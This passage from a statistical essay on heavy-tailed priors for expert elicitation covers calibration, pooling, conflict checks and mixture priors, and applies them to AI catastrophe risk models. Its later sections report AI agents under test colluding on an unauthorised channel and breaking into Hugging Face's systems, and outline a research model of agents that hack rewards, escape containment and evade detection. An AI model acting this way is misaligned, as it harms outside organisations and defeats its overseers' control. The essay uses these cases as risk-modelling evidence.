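People may not be able to predict their own reactions. Gosling recommends feedback, in which the facilitator shows the expert what the fitted distribution implies and invites corrections. His example is the tertiles, which divide the probability into thirds, but these lie in the middle of the distribution. To check the tails, it would be more useful to tell the expert that a value beyond four half-ranges has a 1 in 40 chance under the fitted Cauchy and a 1 in 20 billion chance under the fitted normal, and to ask which is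 closer to the truth.

### How often true values fall outside the range

Checking experts against known answers avoids relying on introspection. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* asks each expert for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the researchers know or learn later. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyse 6,761 such forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. If the experts' ranges were right, 10% of the true values would fall outside them. Across the collection, the true values pile up at the very low and very high percentiles of the experts' distributions.

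Nane and Cooke print the complete results for one study, in which 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 questions. In 128 of the 320 answers, the true value lies outside the expert's stated 90% range. That is 40%, four times the expected share. The worst expert missed 12 of 16 and the best missed one. Nane and Cooke chose this single study to illustrate a different point, so 40% is not an estimate for experts in general.

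A heavier tail would not correct these misses, because every distribution fitted to a 90% range, whether normal or Cauchy, puts exactly 10% of its probability outside it. A miss rate of 40% is evidence that the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, and the direct correction is to widen them. If the errors were normal and centred correctly, ranges about twice as wide would have contained 90% of the true values.

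To learn about tails, we would need to know how far outside the stated range the missed values lie. Suppose 40% of true values fall outside the range. If the errors are normal, less than 0.1% of all true values lie more than four half-ranges from the center, compared with 11% if the errors are Cauchy. In several thousand forecasts, that would be a handful of cases under the normal distribution and several hundred under the Cauchy.

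The percentiles that Nane and Cooke report don't measure this distance. The Classical Model spreads the outer 5% evenly up to a cutoff slightly beyond the most extreme assessment or true value, so a percentile of 0.98 means different distances for different questions. Nane and Cooke describe the tails as poorly constrained in expert data. But Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) state in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that all the underlying data are available, so someone could measure the distances directly.

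The same data could correct an individual expert's width, though only roughly. The Classical Model compares the shares of true values in the four intervals separated by the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles with the expected shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a difference at least that large by chance. An expert who answers ten questions, with two misses on each side and three values in each inner interval, scores about 0.10 despite missing four times as often as expected. Ten questions are enough to detect extreme overconfidence but too few to learn anything about the shape of a tail, because a well-calibrated expert is expected to miss only one.

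Experts also tend to miss on the same questions. On one ice-sheet question, the true value lay below the 5% quantile of 15 of the 20 experts, and on another it lay above the 95% quantile of 15. In that study, differences between questions explain 55% of the variation in the percentiles, while differences between experts explain only 2%. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and adding up their credences as if they were independent would greatly overstate how much data it should take to override them.

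### Pooling the opinions of several experts

When several experts give distributions for the same quantity, the pooling rule also affects the tail. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the densities:

pooled density = w₁π₁(θ) + w₂π₂(θ) + …

where the weights add up to 1. The average can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so far from the centre the heaviest tail dominates. The pool's credence is the lowest credence of any expert with a positive weight.

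*Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result:

pooled density ∝ π₁(θ)^w₁ × π₂(θ)^w₂ × …

When the experts' distributions have power tails, the credence of their logarithmic pool is the weighted average of their credences. For example, if one expert's distribution is Cauchy (credence 2), the other's is a t with 4 degrees of freedom (credence 5), and they have equal weights, the logarithmic pool has credence 3.5 and the linear pool has credence 2.

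A logarithmic pool is light-tailed if even one expert with positive weight gives a normal distribution. Raising a normal density to the power w multiplies its exponent by w, which gives a wider normal curve. If one of 20 experts gives a normal distribution and has a weight of 5%, the standard deviation of that curve is 4.5 times the original. The curve still falls faster than any power, so the pool does too, whatever the other 19 experts believe. For two experts with the same median and range, one normal and one Cauchy, the density at four half-ranges from the median is 0.0016 under linear pooling and about 0.000001 under logarithmic pooling.

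The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because one expert can determine how it responds to a conflict. Suppose 19 experts have normal distributions, one has a Cauchy, and all have the same median and range. A precise observation two half-ranges from the median raises the weight of the Cauchy expert from 5% to 18%, and one four half-ranges away raises it to nearly 100%. The analyst should know whether that expert meant to state a heavy tail or the software simply fitted one.

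Disagreement among experts does not produce a heavy tail either. If two experts have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 10, the linear pool is wide, but its tails are still normal. An observation of 20 with error variance 1 gives a posterior mean of 15, which is the same compromise the second expert's prior would give alone.

A common shortcut is to average the experts' quantiles instead of their densities. Cooke and colleagues call this a "rather severe mistake" and give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. The averaged range, 5 to 6, is as narrow as either expert's and overlaps neither, much like the posterior from two conflicting normal distributions. Averaging the densities spreads the pooled distribution between 0 and 11.

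Averaging only the medians has a similar drawback. In a US study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533 and the true value was 200. The median of the pooled distribution was close to 200, because a few very high estimates move an average much more than a median. Over 570 predictions, typical errors were 46% larger for the average of the medians than for the median of the equally weighted linear pool.

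### Checking for conflict and revising the prior

Another school would not rely on the tails to settle a conflict. If Evans and Moshonov's check, described earlier, gives a small result, the analyst investigates and may replace the prior. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* defends this approach on the grounds that the analyst chooses both the prior and the data model, should test both against the data, and can replace a defective prior much more easily than a defective model. It also cites Al Labadi and Evans's proof that inferences comparing the posterior density with the prior density are the least sensitive to the prior of any Bayesian inferences, but that even these become sensitive when prior and data conflict.

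The strength of this approach is that someone has to look for the cause of the conflict, which may be as simple as an incorrectly recorded exposure. A heavy-tailed prior responds the same way whatever the cause.

*Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* offers an upper bound on the check's result that avoids calculating the marginal density of the observed data, but the bound is wrong. If 100 outcomes are equally probable, none of them is surprising and the check gives 1 for each, but the supposed bound is 0.01, so an analyst who relied on it would find a conflict whatever the outcome.

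A fixed threshold also raises false alarms. If 20 independent elicited quantities all have good priors, a 5% threshold still has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of them.

An analyst might discard the prior whenever the check falls below 5%. In the standard example, with a normal prior and error variance 1, this happens when the observation is more than 2.77 from the prior mean. An observation of 2.77 gives an estimate of 1.39, and one of 2.78 gives 2.78. The prior's pull on the estimate grows with the conflict until the cutoff, then drops to zero. The check therefore determines how much influence the prior has in a conflict, as a tail does, but less smoothly.

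An analyst can use a heavy-tailed prior and still report the check, but the check should use the expert's stated range with a normal tail. If a precise observation is twice as far from the center of that range as its edge is, the tail probability is 0.1% under the normal prior but 5% under a Cauchy prior, so a check based on the Cauchy would barely flag the conflict.

### Mixture priors

The mixture of an informative and a vague prior, described earlier, lies between the two approaches. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed it in 2014, as the *robust mixture prior*, for trials that borrow from earlier trials. If the vague component starts with weight w, its weight after the data arrive is

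w × m_v(x) / (w × m_v(x) + (1 − w) × m_i(x))

where m_v and m_i are the marginal densities of the data under the vague and informative components. A conflict makes m_i tiny, which brings this weight close to 1. The analyst can report the change as a measure of the conflict.

A Student-t prior averages normal distributions over a continuous range of variances. The mixture averages only two, giving 80% weight to a normal with standard deviation 1 and 20% to a normal with standard deviation 10, both centred at 0. The table compares the two priors' pulls in the standard example with error variance 1.

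| Observation x | Normal | Student-t, d = 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 30.00 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The mixture and the t are almost interchangeable up to x = 3. At x = 6 the mixture's informative component has almost no influence, while the t still has some. Beyond that the mixture's influence grows again because its vague component is a normal distribution, but too slowly to matter at most realistic distances.

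The mixture is also wider than its informative component. If that component matches the expert's 90% range, the whole mixture puts about 25% of its probability outside the range. Given the ice-sheet results, this may be an advantage, but the analyst should tell the expert that the prior no longer matches the stated range. The weight w is easier to discuss than degrees of freedom because it is the probability that the informative component doesn't apply.

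*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) is a software package for clinical trials that combines elicitation, pooling, conflict checks and mixture priors. The families it fits to an expert's statements are beta, normal, gamma, lognormal, exponential and Weibull. These don't include the t or the Cauchy, so protection against conflict between prior and data has to come from the mixture or from the analyst's response to a conflict warning.

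In one of Penn's examples, an expert expects 35% of patients to respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 18 of 40 patients do. The check gives 0.43, well above the threshold of 0.05. The package also reports four other measures of conflict, but Penn notes that all five depend on the same distance between prior and data and are not independent evidence. One of them, the surprise index, should be 1.0 by his formula, but the printed value is 0.79, which is the distance divided by the combined standard deviation of prior and data.

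If 32 of the 40 patients had responded, the check would have given a probability of about one in 7,000. The expert's beta prior would still have produced an estimate of 64%, against an observed 80%. Giving a uniform distribution on 0 to 1 a weight of 20% in the prior would have raised the estimate to 78%, because the data would have increased that weight to 97%.

The vague component that Penn's package adds in this example appears to be much wider than that. He reports a standard deviation of 0.456 for the mixture. Since the expert's prior has a weight of 80%, the vague component must have a standard deviation of about 1, yet no distribution between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5. If the component is a normal distribution, about 60% of its probability lies on response rates below zero or above 100%. Because that probability is wasted, the vague component has less influence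 than its 20% weight suggests, and the data would have to conflict somewhat more with the expert's prior before the analysis stopped relying on it.

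## Which tails suit elicited estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rely mostly on expert judgement, because no AI catastrophe has happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives this reason for building the first AI risk models on expert judgement, as nuclear regulators do for power plants. Analysts fit a distribution to each expert's numbers, and the tail of that distribution determines how the estimate would change if events contradicted the expert.

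### The distributions in published models

The most detailed published models come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. For the other eight models, a language model playing several experts supplied the estimates.

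Murray, Quarks and colleagues fit a beta distribution to every probability. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest to a highest value. They chose the beta because it is conjugate, can take many shapes and rules out impossible values. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), mentions the gamma and lognormal as alternatives but uses one conjugate family for simplicity.

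Conjugacy simplifies updating, but these models don't update on incidents. They repeatedly draw values for each factor from the experts' distributions and calculate the resulting damage. If someone did update them, the beta would make the experts' estimates slow to change. An expert who puts a step's success rate at 30%, with a 90% range from 20% to 40%, gets a beta prior equivalent to about 56 past attempts. Ten successes in ten real attempts would have a probability of about six in a million at a 30% success rate, yet they would raise the estimate only to 41%.

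The PERT distribution is stricter still, because it gives no probability at all to values above b. With m as the most probable value, Murray and colleagues set the mean to

(a + 4m + b)/6

which forces the two shape parameters of the beta to add up to 6. It follows that if 5% of the probability lies above some positive value, b can be at most about 2.2 times that value. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance of more than 1,000 attackers. The fitted distribution then rules out more than about 2,200, and if 5,000 appeared, the posterior would crowd against the upper end of the range.

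Murray, Quarks and colleagues report that, after dividing each distribution by its interquartile range, the human experts' distributions for total risk become more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capability rises. But every factor has a highest possible value, so the total does too, and none of these distributions has a heavy tail in the sense used so far. The long tails probably come from multiplying skewed factors and from mixing experts who disagree. Both SaferAI papers acknowledge that the experts describe their uncertainty about average values, which probably understates the risk if rare extreme events dominate, and recommend modelling such events separately.

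*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) puts a heavy tail on outcomes, which differs from putting one on an uncertain probability. In its example, an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods in a warehouse. The picking time follows a gamma distribution fitted to robots without AI, except that with a small probability ε it comes from a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a power tail. Experts choose ε and the weight of the tail, and analysts adjust both as data arrive.

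Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulate how an AI agent under test might break out and harm an outside organisation. They choose beta distributions by judgement for inputs such as the agent's capability and the strength of the security controls. To check their conclusions, they multiply every coefficient in the model by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, and strong controls at every layer come out safest in all 300 trials. But this check also makes a tail assumption, since it excludes errors of more than 25% in any coefficient.

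Other proposals do include updating. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) would use a network of linked probabilities to reconcile experts' assumptions with observations. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) would start from the base rate of harm in each field and refine it with incident data. *CENTRY* (2026) sets priors on the safety of a system's data sets, hardware and models and revises them as the system operates. In these frameworks, the prior's tail matters as soon as a surprising observation arrives.

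### How far the experts disagree

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

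A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 4.5% and a 95% quantile of about 70%, so it describes these answers well. Its parameters add up to about 1.6, so as a prior it would carry as much weight as 1.6 observations. But the survey measures how much people differ, and each of them may be far more certain than that spread suggests.

Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their estimates had a median of 10.0%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. A beta distribution matched to the mean and standard deviation of these answers has an effective sample size of about 42 observations, some 27 times that of the distribution matched to the human answers. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo published surveys, among other things. An analyst who used simulated experts to widen the range of opinion would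 therefore get a much more confident prior based on much the same information. Murray, Quarks and colleagues also found that simulated experts were less uncertain than human ones.

In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results of its 2022 tournament for domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert estimated a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 9%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. In a later debate between people chosen for their opposing views, the concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

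In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 169 participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, so these shorter-term scores give no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk.

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

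One such surprise is weak evidence for heavy tails, because at least one of 38 independent events with a probability of 2.3% each would occur 59% of the time. Both groups erred in the same direction on AI, which is stronger evidence and suggests that they shared a misplaced centre. A prior for several AI quantities should therefore include a shared error term, because separate heavy tails on each quantity would treat the errors as unrelated.

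### Which source to believe

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so the only direct data are years without one. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts can check a flood model against flood records but have no such records for AI catastrophes. They suggest averaging several models, with more weight on those that predict better.

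Years without a catastrophe would barely shift the weights on the two models. If the risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, ten such years would be only 3% more probable under the sceptics' 0.12% than under the concerned side's 20%. Models that started with equal weights would end at 50.7% for the sceptics and 49.3% for the concerned side. A single catastrophe would move more than 99% of the weight to the concerned side, so data can settle this disagreement only in that side's favour.

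An expert's estimate of 30% a year would conflict with ten clean years, which would have a probability of only 3% at that rate. The data should then outweigh the estimate, but only for the systems that existed in those years. If newer systems have raised the rate tenfold, ten clean years under the old systems count as one clean year at the new rate. Unreported events also weaken the record. If observers notice only half of all events, ten years without a reported event count as five clean years. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues more generally that estimates based only on observed outcomes are biased when analysts neglect to imagine catastrophic scenarios. The model can include a separate factor for how much the risk has changed and give that factor a heavy upper tail, so that a long clean record doesn't rule out a sudden rise.

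**Lesser incidents.** In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Ozer and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. These 700 shared a test environment and a means of communication, so their actions are much closer to one observation than to 700. Adding up their credences as if the agents were independent would let a single faulty test override any prior.

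Ozer and colleagues break such an incident into five steps: the agent exploits the scoring of its task, escapes from its test environment, gains usable access elsewhere, keeps that access, and goes undetected long enough to do harm. The Hugging Face case is direct evidence about these steps but much weaker evidence about whether an escaped agent would cause a catastrophe, which requires several further steps.

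For the early steps, the data should outweigh the opinion of an expert who thought those steps nearly impossible, so the prior should be heavy-tailed and the errors ordinary. For the overall probability of catastrophe, it is unclear whether the incident is relevant, so the likelihood should have the heavy tail. This division follows from the theory of credence, but no published AI risk model seems to have used it.

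AI incident reports have other faults. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about biased reporting, missing detail and the difficulty of establishing how much AI contributed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues judged the reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

Tests of AI systems produce far more data, but mostly about capability. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmarks as indicators that a capability exists, but as poor measures of how often people will use it or what the consequences will be. They add that systems may recognise that they are being tested, and that scores on many benchmarks have reached their ceiling.

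Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the SaferAI models, has 40 tasks. If a system solves half of them, its log-odds of success have a standard error of about 0.3. The link from the benchmark to real attacks could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is 2.3 on the log scale. If an analyst included only the sampling error, the benchmark result would outweigh almost any expert's estimate. The score is good evidence of performance on the benchmark, but the likelihood for real-world risk needs an extra error term with a heavy tail.

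In a simulation by Ozer and colleagues, the incident rate is 2.5% when controls are weak. They compare this with an experiment in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. The two rates differ by a factor of 18, but Ozer and colleagues consider them not obviously incompatible because the settings differ so much. That is reasonable, but if rates that far apart can count as compatible, the comparison can hardly confirm or refute a prior.

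Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with AI assistance than without it, which is closer to the quantities in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the studies' results with the model's estimates before adding those results to the model. This amounts to the check for prior-data conflict described earlier.

### One estimate under nine priors

In this invented example, an expert puts the probability p of an AI-caused disaster of a defined size at 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 9.2%. The range is symmetric on the log-odds scale because each end differs from the 1% estimate by a factor of ten in the odds.

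All the priors in the table match the median. The beta also matches the upper end of the range, but it has no parameter left to match the lower end, so it puts 18% of its probability below 0.1%, where the expert put 5%. The second row is a widened normal distribution, and all the other priors match both ends.

The first column of figures gives the prior probability that p exceeds one half. The second gives the mean of p, which is the chance of a disaster next year. The third gives that chance after a year with one undisputed disaster, when it equals the mean of p² divided by the mean of p.

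The last column assumes one doubtful report instead. Suppose that a year without a relevant disaster still has a 10% chance of producing a report that looks like one. The likelihood of a report is then

p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

which never falls below 0.1, however small p is.

| Prior on the log-odds | p above 50% | Chance next year | After one clear disaster | After one doubtful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
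| Normal (logit-normal) | 0.05% | 2.4% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Normal, range twice as wide | 5% | 8.3% | 45% | 24% |
| Beta on p | Less than 0.001% | 2.3% | 7% | 3.2% |
| Logistic | 0.3% | 2.5% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Student-t, d = 7 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 16% | 5.1% |
| Student-t, d = 4 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 23% | 6.7% |
| Student-t, d = 3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 28% | 8.1% |
| Cauchy | 2.5% | 3.9% | 57% | 18% |
| Student-t, d = 4, above the median and normal below | 0.7% | 2.7% | 23% | 6.7% |

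Before any disaster, all the priors that match the expert's range, except the Cauchy, give a 2.3% to 2.9% chance of a disaster next year. After one clear disaster, the estimates range from 7% to 57%.

The beta prior acts like a record of about half a disaster in 20 years, so one more disaster in one more year gives an estimate of 1.45 in 20.5, or about 7%. A gamma prior on an annual rate would behave similarly, and a lognormal prior would resemble the logit-normal. A uniform prior on p, which uses no expert judgment, gives 67% after one disaster. The Cauchy prior's 57% is close to that, so a single disaster overrides most of the expert's estimate.

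The logistic prior and the t prior with 7 degrees of freedom give almost the same results here. In the limit of extreme conflict between prior and data, the logistic keeps some influence and the t loses it, but one disaster in one year is too little evidence to show the difference. The t priors with 3 and 4 degrees of freedom discount the expert's estimate more but still give it considerable weight.

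The prior in the last row has the same upper half as the full t prior with 4 degrees of freedom, and its results are the same to the precision shown. A lighter lower tail therefore makes no visible difference to the results when a disaster happens. It helps after a long record without disasters, when a heavy lower tail would push the estimate towards absurdly small values.

Widening the normal prior changes the answers more than replacing it with a t prior that has 3 or more degrees of freedom. If the expert's range should have been twice as wide, as ranges from ice-sheet experts suggested, the corrected 90% range is about 0.01% to 50%. The chance of a disaster next year is then 8.3%, and one clear disaster raises it to 45%. Using one of these t priors to correct for an expert's overconfidence barely changes the next-year estimate, so evidence of overconfidence is mainly a reason to widen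 the range.

The better argument for a heavy upper tail is novelty. Experts extrapolate from systems they know, and a disaster may result from a mechanism that none of them considered. They can't know how large the resulting error would be, so they assume more than they know if they use a distribution that rules out large errors. Participants in the forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress, which fits this argument, though their errors concerned the speed of progress and not the harm it causes.

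The strongest objection to a heavy-tailed prior is that unreliable evidence shifts the estimate as easily as reliable evidence does. With the Cauchy prior, wrongly recording a doubtful report as a clear disaster raises the estimate from 4% to 57%. With a t prior with 4 degrees of freedom, the same error produces an estimate of 23%. If the likelihood accounts for the doubt about the report, the estimate falls to 18% with the Cauchy prior and under 7% with the t prior.

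Treating the report as doubtful cuts the estimate by more than half in every row except the widened normal's, where the cut is nearly half. Changing the degrees of freedom from 3 to 7 has a smaller effect, so an analyst should spend more effort on estimating the probability that a report is false or irrelevant than on choosing the exact tail of the prior. If that probability is 10%, a single report can favour a p near 1 over a p near 0 by at most ten to one.

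This protection also weakens the response to accurate reports. Under the t prior with 4 degrees of freedom, a real disaster that the analyst treats as doubtful raises the estimate to 6.7% instead of 23%. The analyst has to set the probability of a false report before the incident, because afterwards people who believed the risk was low will be inclined to call the report irrelevant.

### Expected loss and Weitzman's dismal theorem

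Decisions often depend on expected loss, the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss. If a disaster caused a fixed loss, the expected loss in the example would be proportional to the chance of a disaster next year, which is the mean of p. Although the Cauchy and the logit-normal match the same range, the Cauchy's expected loss is 1.7 times as large, because more than half of its mean comes from the small chance that p exceeds one half.

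The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, how much further this can go. Suppose that future consumption is e^Y times today's, so that Y is its growth on the log scale. Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich, in proportion to consumption to the power −η. The value of one more unit in the future is then the average of

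e^(−ηY)

If Y is normal with a known variance, the average of e^(−ηY) is finite. If analysts must estimate the variance from limited data, averaging over their uncertainty about it turns the normal into a Student-t, as in de Finetti's argument about outliers. The tail of the t shrinks only as a power of Y, while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially as Y falls, so the average is infinite. A log-t prior on a rate has no mean for the same reason. If the average is infinite, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future. More data don't make the average finite, because the distribution remains a t for any finite number of observations.

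Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he limited how bad the worst outcome could be and linked the limit to the value people place on avoiding a death. The answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows well. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that besides a heavy tail, the result requires the value of a unit of consumption to grow without bound as consumption approaches zero.

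For an annual probability of an AI disaster, the theorem doesn't apply directly, because p can't exceed 1 and its mean is always finite. The trouble returns with the size of the loss. Murray, Quarks and colleagues think the damage from a single cyberattack probably has a fat-tailed distribution. In the generalised Pareto distribution, with scale σ and tail parameter ξ, the mean is

σ/(1 − ξ)

for ξ below 1, and infinite otherwise. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the median by only 16% but the mean fivefold. An expert would struggle to distinguish between the two from experience of typical losses, but a decision based on expected loss would depend on which one the analyst chose.

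One remedy is to ask experts about extreme losses directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, who gave a probability distribution for the severity of harm from each AI risk over five years. The probability of the most severe level therefore comes from the experts rather than from a fitted curve. But that level covers financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A 1% chance of a loss at that level adds $1 billion to the expected loss if the loss is $100 billion and $100 billion if it is $10 trillion, so the shape of the tail within the top level still matters.

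A decision-maker who wants to depend less on the tail can use a different criterion, such as the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount. Murray, Quarks and colleagues mention that some decision-makers may prefer this. In the invented example, an analyst could report a 5% probability that p is above 9.2%, a figure that is the same for every prior that matches the upper end of the range.

### What would test the choice

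Neither SaferAI paper compares its distributions with heavier-tailed ones, and Ozer and colleagues state that there is no real-world frequency to check their absolute rates against. No published study appears to have tested whether normal, logistic or t tails fit expert estimates of AI risk. The preference here for a t upper tail with about 4 to 7 degrees of freedom on the log-odds, and a lighter lower tail, is therefore an inference from the theory, the invented example and a judgement that one clear disaster should move the estimate a long way without discarding the expert's view.

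Predictions that resolve within a few years would provide the closest thing to a test. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results and then compare the two. If the experts also state 90% ranges, we can measure how far each result lies from their median in units of half the range's width. If the ranges are right, the tail probabilities given earlier imply that, out of 200 independent predictions, about 0.2 will miss by more than two half-widths under normal tails, 2.6 under a t with 4 degrees of freedom and 10 under a Cauchy. Two hundred predictions would therefore be enough to distinguish a Cauchy from a normal, but could easily fail to distinguish the t from a normal.
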